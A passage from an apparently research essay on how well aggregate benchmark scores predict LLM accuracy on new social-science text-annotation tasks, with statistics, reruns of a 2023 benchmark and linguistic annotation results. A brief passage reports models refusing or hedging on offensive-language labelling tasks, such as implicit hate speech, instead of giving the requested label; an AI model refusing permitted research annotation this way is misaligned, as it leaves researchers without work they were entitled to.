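| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Error rates like these do occur. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find suspicious labels in existing datasets and estimated that 6 to 21 percent were wrong. Over two-thirds of the labels that the models judged wrong with more than 95 percent confidence were human errors. With 21 percent of labels wrong, GPT-5's lower-quartile accuracy of 0.714 would correspond to a true accuracy of about 0.87.

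Random label errors can't explain the lowest scores. For a perfect model to score 0.50, half the labels would have to be wrong. A mismatch between the labels and the automatically generated definitions is a more plausible explanation. Some low scores may therefore reflect flaws in the test, but researchers who define their own concepts poorly will have the same problem.

Re-labelling studies partly support the argument. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed texts on which OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o had disagreed with the gold label. The annotators were at fault in 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. That is a large share, but most of the errors were still the models' own. Reviews of this kind can also only raise a model's score, not lower it, because nobody rechecks the texts on which the model and the annotators made the same mistake.

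Seeing a model's label can sway reviewers too. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers, therefore showed annotators the model's label only after they had judged the text themselves. The model still identified some cases that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

Reviewing the labels a second time sometimes doesn't settle whether the model or the human was right. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts chose between GPT-4's labels and the gold labels for distorted patterns of thinking. Each expert split about evenly between the two, and one rejected both labels in 45 percent of cases. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models and humans highlighted passages containing errors or propaganda. Reviewers judged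 only 45.3 percent of a sample of human highlights to be correct, about the same as for the models, but the models' correct highlights shared only 24 percent of their characters with the human ones. Each side had found things the other missed, so low agreement didn't mean that one side was right.

Asirvatham and colleagues treat agreement between individual humans as the ceiling on a model's score, but the ceiling is usually higher. Suppose three annotators are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two of them will agree on 82 percent of texts, but their majority vote will be right on about 97 percent, so a perfect model would match the majority vote that often.

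The same reasoning applies to politeness. GPT-5's correlation was 0.523, higher than the typical crowdworker's 0.446 but far below the best possible score. A rater who knew the consensus exactly would have reached about 0.83, if five people rated each request and their deviations from the consensus were independent.

### What the collection says about the next task

If a researcher's next task were drawn at random from the 1,141, the researcher could expect, before reading any texts, that GPT-5's accuracy would be about 0.81, with a one-in-four chance of less than 0.714. This is useful for deciding whether a project is worth trying. If a study needed labels for three such tasks, and the tasks were independent, the chance of accuracy below 0.714 on at least one would be about 58 percent.

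A researcher's next task is not a random draw from the collection, however, because the collection contains only tasks that somebody had already labelled, tagged and shared under an open licence. It leaves out passages within documents and material that researchers can't publish, such as confidential interviews. Tasks with only 200 texts are also too small to test very rare categories. Because the pipeline generated the definitions, the collection doesn't directly test whether a model can follow a detailed codebook that departs from the everyday meaning of a word, which many social scientists need it to do. The collection is good evidence of how models handle common concepts in shareable documents, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a new construct.

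In their February paper, Asirvatham and colleagues reply that they never promised success on every task. They argue that human annotators also make mistakes, and that a researcher who would have accepted human labels has little reason to demand more of a model. They recommend checking "a handful of datapoints" to make sure the model applies the concept correctly, but consider comprehensive validation unnecessary in most cases. The researcher must judge whether a new task is similar enough to those tested in the paper.

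By May, Asirvatham and colleagues had moved closer to their critics. In slides for a conference at Stanford, they acknowledged "visible but limited lower-tail failures" and wrote that "validation remains necessary". They advised checking results against human labels, external outcomes or a hand-audited sample "when possible", and argued that researchers can often identify the harder tasks beforehand.

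The comparison with human annotators is fair, but models still need validation. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, argue that validation "does not privilege humans over models". It compares a measure with an explicit standard that other people can inspect and dispute. The standard may be a human codebook, an administrative record or a scientific instrument. Where annotators still disagree, the definition may need more work. On this reasoning, bad gold labels are a reason to improve the standard, and even a model that reads better than people would need to be checked against one.

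The number of texts checked also matters. If a handful means ten, a model working at chance on a yes-or-no task would get nine or more right only about 1 percent of the time, so the check would expose most complete failures. But a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 would score that well about 15 percent of the time.

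## The view that aggregate scores are a fair guide, and what an average leaves out

Many people choose a model by its place on a leaderboard. They expect a model that is good at most things to be good at the next thing too.

### Models that do well in one subject do well in most

The largest recent study of this pattern uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with subjects from abstract algebra to sociology. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 4,272 models answered 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, and correlated the models' scores for each pair of subjects. The median correlation was 0.916 and the lowest was 0.489, so models that did well in one subject usually did well in others.

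Xie and colleagues also estimated each model's general ability and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking in each subject. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| Sociology | 0.983 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
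| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Models rank on social-science questions much as they do overall. But these are exam questions about sociology or psychology, and answering them is a different task from applying a codebook to a text. The models are also less varied than one would expect from their number. About 98 percent are versions that hobbyists and small teams made from a fairly small set of base models, and versions of the same base model probably share strengths and weaknesses.

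In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor lay behind the scores. Researchers now look for such a factor in language models by measuring how much of the variation in scores one underlying dimension can explain. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the share at 66 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

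The answer changes with the choice of benchmarks and models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the main dimension accounted for only about half the variation in a set that included video and computer-use tests. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions a 2023 analysis that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Still, nobody in this literature finds that abilities are unrelated. In Epoch AI's collection, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories.

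### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

A plain average is unfair when models have taken different tests, because a model that sat only the easy ones will look better than it is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The statistical method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

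expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch fits C, D and a to all the known scores together. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they test, the fit can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

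Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index fits its own benchmarks well, with a median correlation of 0.90, though its correlation with one benchmark is only 0.46. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the index is built from those benchmarks' scores.

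The index can give a useful forecast of a new model's score on a benchmark in the collection, because D and a are already known from other models. A researcher with a new codebook doesn't have D and a, and estimating them would require gold labels to score several models on that codebook. Epoch AI presents the index as a measure of broad capability, says that index values are meaningful only in comparison with other models, and warns that a specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field.

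### Four parts of a score

A simple model separates what an aggregate can tell a researcher from what it can't:

score = overall mean + model effect + task effect + model-by-task interaction

The overall mean is the average score over all models and tasks. The model effect is how far one model's average is above or below the overall mean, and the task effect is how far one task's average is above or below it. The interaction is what remains of a model's score on a task after accounting for these three, such as when the model does worse than its general ability and the task's difficulty would suggest.

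The numbers below are invented.

| | Topic | Tone | Blame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A leaderboard would list Model A's score as 0.75, which is the overall mean of 0.70 plus a model effect of 0.05. But Model A scores only 0.48 at identifying who a text blames. The task is hard for both models, which lowers the score by 0.20, and Model A is particularly weak at it, which lowers the score by another 0.07. A researcher studying blame needs all four terms, but the leaderboard score includes only the first two.

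High correlations across domains are evidence of a large model effect relative to the interaction, but they don't measure the task effect. If every model scored 40 points lower on one task, the ranking and the correlations would stay the same. The uniformly low scores on the empathy task, for example, were mostly a task effect. MMLU has task effects too. On every marketing question, more than half of the models were right, while on most high school mathematics questions, fewer than half were.

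The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. If interactions are independent and equally variable across tasks, the expected correlation between two tasks is

r = variance of model effects / (variance of model effects + variance of interactions)

Suppose the interactions have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. In a sample of weak and strong models whose general abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, r is 225 / (225 + 20.25), or 0.92. With the same interactions, r is only 9 / (9 + 20.25), or 0.31, among a few leading models whose general abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points. Most published correlations come from samples like the first, but a researcher choosing between the best current models is comparing models like those in the second.

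Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes the same point about time, that later models are better than early ones at everything, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. When he analysed shorter periods separately, the main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The fall fits the formula, but the samples are tiny. With four models, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

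The four terms also show that aggregates are most useful for comparing two models on the same task, because the task effect is the same for both and cancels out. Suppose each model's interaction term is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model whose average is 0.10 higher than another's will then be the better choice on a new task about 92 percent of the time, but with a lead of 0.02 that falls to about 61 percent. A large lead on a relevant leaderboard is therefore a good reason to try one model before another, while a small lead is a weak reason. Whatever its size, the lead doesn't give the researcher much idea of how accurate the labels will be.

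### From an average to the next task

Suppose a model's accuracy over 25 tasks has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

0.15 / √25 = 0.03

That looks precise, but it describes the average over all tasks of this kind. A single new task can lie as far from the average as the old ones did. The 95 percent range for its score is

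0.70 ± 2.06 × 0.15 × √(1 + 1/25), or about 0.70 ± 0.32

The 2.06 is the usual multiplier for 25 observations. The range runs from 0.38 to slightly over 1, which in practice covers results from useless to perfect.

If each of the 25 tasks had 500 texts, the same data would give three quite different margins.

| What the range is for | 95% range |
|---|---|
| The average on the same 25 tasks, with new texts | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
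| The average over all tasks of this kind | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| The score on one new task | 0.70 ± 0.32 |

Adding tasks to the benchmark gives a better estimate of the average and of the spread, but it doesn't reduce the spread, so it hardly narrows the range for a new task. With 100 tasks and the same spread, the standard error of the average would fall by half, to 0.015, but the range for a new task would still be about ±0.30.

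The range is approximate because accuracy can't exceed 1, so the scores can't follow a normal distribution exactly. A rougher calculation avoids that assumption. If the new task is as likely as each of the 25 benchmark tasks to be the one the model does worst on, the chance of that is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent.

Both calculations assume that the new task is a random draw from the same population as the 25, which is as doubtful here as it was for the 1,141 tasks from Hugging Face. If the researcher's task is a kind the benchmark leaves out, the true range may be wider or have a different centre. No formula can correct for this, because the 25 scores contain no information about tasks unlike them.

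### The fixed-effect fallacy

Treating the narrow margin as if it covered new tasks is an old statistical mistake. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment from the 1960s. Suppose people can spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter tests a group of people on a list of each and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another uses different lists and finds the opposite, also significantly. Both results are correct for the words on the lists, and testing more people would only make the experimenters more certain. But they are wrong to generalise from a short list to all nouns or verbs, as if the choice of words made no difference. Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

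Ball and colleagues argue that claims about language models are especially prone to it. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of two repeated words, and ran each version of the task 500 times. The results for lists of 20 words were as follows.

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| "Mango" and "peach", question before the list | 48.2% |
| The same, but with "airedale" and "aspidistra" | 29.6% |
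| The same as the first, but with "mango" about 70% of the time | 30.8% |
| "Mango" and "peach", list before the question | 76.2% |

The usual formula gives a margin of about 4 points around the 48.2 percent, but it accounts only for chance in which lists came up. Moving the question to the end changed the result by 28 points. Ball and colleagues therefore call the usual margin a lower bound, meaning that the true margin for "counting words in a list" is at least 4 points and possibly far more.

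GPT-4 is an old model, and models of its kind were known to be weak at counting without working through the steps, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The statistical argument does not depend on those percentages. An annotation score also comes from one selection of texts, one codebook and usually one prompt, and anyone who generalises beyond these has to show that other choices would have produced similar scores.

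The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since included this distinction in its advice on evaluation. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the exact questions in a benchmark) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider set of questions like them). They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy did not differ significantly in generalized accuracy.

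NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, also describes a difference in consistency that average scores hide. A set of models scored roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic question varied more between attempts. Asking several times and taking the most common answer might well improve the logic score, but would do little for a table question that a model always gets wrong.

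Even generalized accuracy covers only more questions of the same sort. A researcher who moves from tables to empathy has left that population too.

### Averages within a single task

An average over the texts of one task can hide as much as an average over tasks. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy but misclassified 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

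As in the populism example, accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. With those error rates, it would be about 96 percent on a set of photographs that was one-tenth darker-skinned women and nine-tenths lighter-skinned men, and about 82 percent on a set with half of each. The same can happen when a chatbot labels posts in two dialects or speeches by two parties. For a social scientist comparing the two groups, the difference in error rates may matter more than the overall score.

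Burnell and colleagues also describe a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The overall comparison would favour replacing the radiologists, but the missed cancers suggest that the radiologists and the system would do better together. Two language models with equal accuracy can likewise be wrong about different texts.

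Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators break down results by any feature likely to affect performance, explain how they combined scores, design benchmarks that vary those features on purpose, and publish the result for every item along with its labels. The last would be the most useful to a social scientist, because someone studying short, sarcastic posts could calculate a score for just the posts of that kind in an existing benchmark. One analysis they cite found that only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

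Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down scores has drawbacks. Somebody has to label the features, and the groups become small. A model that misses 3 of 10 texts in a subgroup may have been unlucky, and a researcher who examines 40 subgroups will find a few bad ones by chance. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance, using large and varied samples, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

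### How little social science the usual benchmarks contain

The range of ±0.32 assumes that a researcher's task resembles those in the benchmark, which is probably untrue for much of social science. Chatelain and colleagues found few social-science tasks even in a recent survey of benchmarks with a section on the social sciences.

Social scientists report how well their classifiers work, but they have no tradition of competing on shared test sets, so their labelled data stay scattered across projects. Computer scientists who work on social topics concentrate on tasks with commercial uses, such as detecting sentiment and hate speech. Social scientists also often define concepts to suit a particular study. One political scientist built her own classifier because no existing tool distinguished hateful messages to politicians from merely critical ones and from supportive ones.

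The 27 datasets in BenCSSmark, Chatelain and colleagues' benchmark, give an idea of what the usual benchmarks leave out. In one, the task is to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto pledges a reform. In others, it is to decide whether a radio commentator is making a political prediction, or whether a newspaper article on music is recommending something. Some tasks look conventional but involve unusual material. Chatelain and colleagues point out that a social scientist would hardly treat studying how an issue is framed in today's social media posts as the same task as studying its framing in early twentieth-century newspapers.

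This is evidence of a gap in testing, not of poor performance. Chatelain and colleagues say it is unknown how well models do on the more unusual tasks. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because copyright and personal data have kept the collection closed so far.

Whether the gap matters depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI considers two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a model that improves at mathematics and programming should also improve at coding manifestos. In a "contingent" world, scores rise together because developers work on each of the abilities customers want, separately but at the same time. An aggregate would then be a poor guide to any task that nobody has worked on, and developers have little commercial reason to work on most social-science constructs.

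Epoch found a smaller second dimension in the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. They were relatively good at tasks in which a model acts on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The second dimension was only borderline significant, and both explanations may be partly right. MMLU can't be used to decide between them, since developers have known its subjects for years. A better test would be whether scores on unusual, unpublished tasks follow the general ranking. Collections like BenCSSmark could also be used for this.

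### How weights can reverse a ranking

Every aggregate gives each task a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. A plain average treats all tasks as equally important. Burnell and colleagues note that in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. Pooling all the questions instead gives more weight to tasks with more questions. In the MMLU data, professional law has 1,534 questions and college physics has 91, so law would count almost 17 times as much.

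That is enough to change the winner. The item counts below are real and the scores are invented.

| | Law (1,534 questions) | Physics (91 questions) | Average of the two subjects | Share of all questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Model B has the higher average if every subject counts equally, but weighting every question equally puts Model A ahead. Both averages are valid, though a legal scholar would want Model A regardless of which model ranked first.

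With real models, the choice of method often changes little at the top of the ranking. Xie and colleagues' ranking by general ability shared 19 of its top 20 models with a ranking by plain average. But when they forced all 56 subjects into one common order, allowing no differences between them, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, was 13th by plain average, 17th by their preferred method and 734th under the common order. Many of the models that fell furthest had done particularly well on questions in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics that counted as uninformative under the common order.

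One remedy is to let users choose the tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, meaning it is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests. An index for text annotation would be more relevant to social scientists than any of these, but it would still cover only the constructs included in it.

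### Summaries that leave less out

Defenders of aggregate scores can fairly reply that nobody has time to read thousands of results. Burnell himself told VentureBeat that single figures let readers and customers quickly grasp a system's performance, but he complained that they give too little information to act on. GPT-4 had reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. A law firm would need to know which questions it got wrong, but its developers hadn't reported them.

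The easiest improvement is to report the spread next to the mean. Suppose two models both average 0.70, the first with a standard deviation of 0.05 across tasks and the second with 0.15, and a researcher needs at least 0.60 on a new task. If the scores are roughly normal and the new task is like the old ones, the first model has about a 2 percent chance of falling short and the second about 25 percent. A leaderboard that reports only means would rank them equally. The scores have to be on a comparable scale, however, or part of the spread will reflect different chance baselines.

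Reporting the worst task score appeals to cautious users because it keeps readers from assuming that a high average means competence on every task. But the lowest score depends heavily on the number of tasks. For a model with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the lowest of 25 scores would be about 0.41 on average, and the lowest of 100 would be about 0.32. The model would seem to get worse just because it was tested on more tasks. The lowest score is also the one most likely to come from a bad set of gold labels.

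A full table of results by task takes more space but lets readers apply their own weights, ignore tasks they don't care about and find the one closest to theirs. A table for 25 tasks would have 25 rows, ideally with the number of texts and the chance baseline for each. Chatelain and colleagues suggest tagging each dataset by period, discipline, cultural area and type of task, so that users can filter the results instead of relying on a combined score. The main weakness of a full table is that readers have to judge which task is closest to their own. GPT-4 scored very differently on two labels for the same immigration speeches, which suggests that readers could easily choose the wrong row.

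## Have stronger models narrowed the differences between tasks?

Pangakis and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, performed much better on some tasks than on others. If such differences shrink as models improve, a researcher choosing a model today can largely ignore that result; otherwise, the advice to check every task still applies. The most direct evidence comes from rerunning an old set of tests with new models.

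### The 2023 benchmark

Ziems and colleagues tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4, on 20 classification tasks and five writing tasks. For each classification task they drew at most 500 texts from an existing dataset.

In one task, the model names the figure of speech in a sentence, for example by labelling "put your heads together" an idiom. In another, it decides whether two posts use a word in the same sense, such as "impostor" in "impostor syndrome" and in a joke about running away from an "impostor friend". In others, it determines whether a tweet favours or opposes Donald Trump, whether a reply on Reddit changed the original poster's mind, or which grammatical feature of Indian English a sentence contains.

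The chatbots of 2023 seldom matched a smaller model trained on labelled examples, but larger chatbots did better than smaller ones, which was a reason to expect progress. Ziems and colleagues also expected performance on one task to predict performance on others. They wrote that a high score on politeness would "strongly indicate" a broader ability to recognise the social norms of conversation.

### The same tests with newer models

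On 20 September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 19 chatbots on 18 of the classification tasks, with the same texts, gold labels and prompts. They left out two tasks that don't have a fixed list of labels. They were mainly studying Jev, the system that picks from a list instead of writing text, and included the chatbots for comparison.

The table shows macro-F1 for ten of the tasks. The trained model is RoBERTa-large, and the last column gives the best of the 19 chatbots on each task.

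| Task | Chance | Trained model | GPT-4, 2023 | Best chatbot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 17.5 | 92.5 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Word sense | 50.0 | 62.3 | 21.2 | 84.9 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 26.9 | 83.9 (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Ideology of news articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 51.5 | 82.6 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Stance on Trump | 33.3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
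| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Future toxicity | 50.0 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 63.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Indian English features | 3.3 | 3.0 | 23.2 | 59.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Implicit hate speech | 16.7 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 59.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 6.4 | 31.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Scores on figurative language have risen from 17.5 for GPT-4 to 92.0 for Claude Opus 5 and slightly more for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On stance, the best 2026 model only matches GPT-4. Stance and the film-trope task are the only two of the 18 tasks on which no 2026 chatbot beats GPT-4's published score.

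A model's score on politeness is a poor guide to its score on empathy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on both tasks, but it got 67.8 on politeness and only 31.4 on empathy, even though both are three-way ratings with the same chance baseline.

Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict from a conversation's first two messages whether it would turn toxic, and it reached only 64.6. The best chatbot now reaches 63.0. Two messages probably don't contain enough information for anyone to do much better. This doesn't explain the low scores on empathy, because RoBERTa reached 71.6 on that task.

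RoBERTa still beats the best chatbot on nine of the 17 tasks for which it has a score. The gap is less than 10 points on eight of those nine, but 40 on empathy. This comparison favors the chatbots because it picks the best of 19 separately for each task, after seeing the scores. Six different models came first on at least one task. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first on seven at $0.86 per 1,000 texts, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive at $7.90, came first on none.

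### Mean and spread

A researcher usually picks one model, so the spread of a single model's scores across tasks matters more. The figures below cover 17 tasks and leave out the film-trope task, because its published chance score of 36.9 is far too high for guessing among dozens of labels, and the 2023 and 2026 scores may not be comparable.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest task | Highest task |
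|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 3.7 (implicit hate) | 76.0 (stance) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | 68.2 | 14.7 | 27.1 (empathy) | 92.5 (figurative language) |

The mean rose by almost 30 points and the standard deviation fell by a third. Some of the spread comes from the tasks' different chance baselines, but the standard deviation is still lower for Gemini (23) than for GPT-4 (37) when each score is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

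Taken at face value, this is evidence that the differences are shrinking, but it is not very strong. With 17 tasks, the Pitman-Morgan test, a standard way to compare two spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the unscaled scores. Gemini's best and worst tasks are still 65 points apart, compared with 72 for GPT-4. A more serious problem is that some of GPT-4's scores are so low that they probably don't measure its ability to label texts.

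### Failed answers in 2023

GPT-4 scored below chance on seven of the 17 tasks. On some it did worse than a program that gives every text the same label, which would have a macro-F1 of 33.3 on a balanced task with two labels. GPT-4 scored 21.2 on word sense, 26.9 on misinformation and 28.6 on whether a Reddit reply changed somebody's mind. If every answer had been a permitted label, GPT-4 would have had to get more than half the texts wrong to score this low, and neither guessing nor favouring one label would produce that many errors.

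A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 often replied with something other than a permitted label. Ziems and colleagues scored answers by simple text matching, so a refusal or a hedge would count as an error. They had noticed in early trials that models hedged when uncertain, refused to engage with offensive language and invented labels. They designed their prompts to prevent this, but the prompts may have worked less well on GPT-4. GPT-4's lowest score was on implicit hate speech, where refusals would be most likely.

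An older model's results support this explanation. Ziems and colleagues released ChatGPT's individual answers from when it ran on GPT-3.5, and Ibrahim and Zaki matched them to the texts in 14 tasks. Their counts imply that ChatGPT labelled 56 percent of the texts correctly on word sense, 53 percent on changed minds and 30 percent on implicit hate. GPT-4 is unlikely to have been so much worse than its predecessor. Counting the unusable answers in GPT-4's released output would test this inference.

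Output problems have caused very low scores in other studies too. In one recent benchmark of linguistic tasks, most models were more than 97 percent accurate at modernising sixteenth- and seventeenth-century spelling, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 32 percent. It had filled the answer column with phrases such as "no change" instead of the word itself.

ChatGPT's answers therefore make a better baseline than GPT-4's published scores. The table gives accuracy, calculated from Ibrahim and Zaki's counts.

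| Task | ChatGPT, 2023 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | 56% | 85% |
| Persuasive strategy | 41% | 73% |
| Indian English features | 16% | 47% |
| Politeness | 51% | 67% |
| Administrator or not | 62% | 68% |
| Stance on Trump | 72% | 76% |
| Empathy | 38% | 37% |
| **Mean of all 14 tasks** | **48%** | **66%** |
| **Standard deviation** | **14 points** | **13 points** |

On these figures, average accuracy rose by 18 points, but the spread between tasks hardly changed. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 tasks and by less than 10 on five, including empathy, where it fell slightly. When the scores are rescaled for chance, the standard deviation grew from about 15 to 19, partly because ChatGPT had scored close to chance on several tasks.

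However, this result is fragile, because dropping a single task can change whether the differences appear to have narrowed. The unscaled standard deviation falls from 14.3 to 10.6 points without the empathy task, but rises from 11.0 to 12.5 without the Indian English task.

Over the 14 tasks, Gemini, the newer model, correctly labelled 1,775 texts that ChatGPT had got wrong, but it mislabelled 719 that ChatGPT had got right. Some of those 719 were surely lucky guesses by ChatGPT, especially on tasks with two labels. Still, a team that changes models halfway through a project may introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

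### Whether the 2026 scores are too low

Several features of the rerun may have lowered the newer models' scores. The first is its use of prompts from 2023. Reusing them was the right way to isolate the effect of the model, but a researcher today would probably write fuller instructions. Even small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line asking for the model's confidence and checked its effect on three tasks. Accuracy typically changed by less than 2 points, but the largest change was 11.4 points, on implicit hate speech.

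The OpenAI and Google models also ran at "low" reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before answering. Kimi K2.6 ran with reasoning switched off because it had often used up its allowance on reasoning and returned no answer. More reasoning might raise the scores, but nobody has tested whether it would help most on the tasks where the models do poorly or on those where they already do well.

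Failed answers, which contain no usable label, are less of a concern for the best models. Ibrahim and Zaki reran Gemini 3.8 Flash with software that restricted its answers to the listed labels. Its median score rose from 66.9 to 67.6, and its empathy score from 27.1 to 29.2. Failed answers still matter a lot for some other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label for 266 of the 498 texts on implicit hate, which is the main reason its accuracy was only 26 percent. It was right on about 55 percent of the texts it labeled.

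Wrong or disputed gold labels also lower scores, and may be why stance has stayed near 76. With such labels, a model may also score higher by learning patterns specific to one dataset. The emotion labels, for instance, come from an automatic procedure applied to tweets. The best chatbot scored 61.9 on them, while decider-2b, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, scored 81.0. The small model may have seen similar emotion data in training, which would explain why it beat far larger models on emotion but trailed them badly on figurative language, where it scored 40.2.

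Memorization could also have inflated the chatbots' scores. All 18 datasets were public before developers trained these models, and Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that they can't rule it out. If a model memorized some datasets and not others, part of the spread in its scores reflects what it memorized rather than how hard the tasks are.

The study included Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, but not the newer GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Any of these might do much better on empathy. Earlier scores are a weak basis for predicting whether they will, because scores on figurative language rose from below chance to over 90 in three years while those on stance did not change.

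### Linguistic annotation

Results are more favourable in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (November 2026), in which Tichý, Marklová and colleagues tested 48 models on nine tasks in modern and historical English. The best accuracy on each task was as follows.

| Task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identifying Middle English nouns | over 99% |
| Finding the dictionary form of Old English words | 98.7% |
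| Classifying "-ing" clauses | about 98% |
| Singular or plural in Old English nouns | about 98% |
| Modernising early modern spelling | 98.0% |
| Parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters | about 97% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.3% |
| Function of the word "like" in conversation | about 95% |
| Correcting learners' prepositions | 93.6% |

The best results on the easiest and hardest tasks differ by less than 6 points. Weaker models varied more between tasks. Qwen3.8 27B, a small open model, was over 90 percent accurate on "-ing" clauses but only 61 percent accurate at telling singular from plural in Old English. The best models closed that gap, with about 98 percent accuracy on both tasks.

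These tasks may suit chatbots better than those in the older benchmark for several reasons. The linguists knew the annotation rules well and wrote prompts similar to the instructions they would give to people. For the word "like", the model worked through a series of decisions. For the Old English dictionary forms, a separate program checked each answer against a dictionary and could prompt the model to try again, which typically added 6.5 points. Most of the categories also have fairly explicit grammatical definitions, unlike empathy or politeness.

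Accuracy also overstates performance on some of the tasks. About 74 percent of the words in the spelling task needed no change, so a program that copied every word would score about 74 percent. In part-of-speech tagging, the best macro-F1 was about 87, which was 10 points below the best accuracy, because the models did worse on rare tags. The list of best results also mixes different models, like the table of 2026 chatbots above. Only eight of the 48 models attempted all nine tasks.

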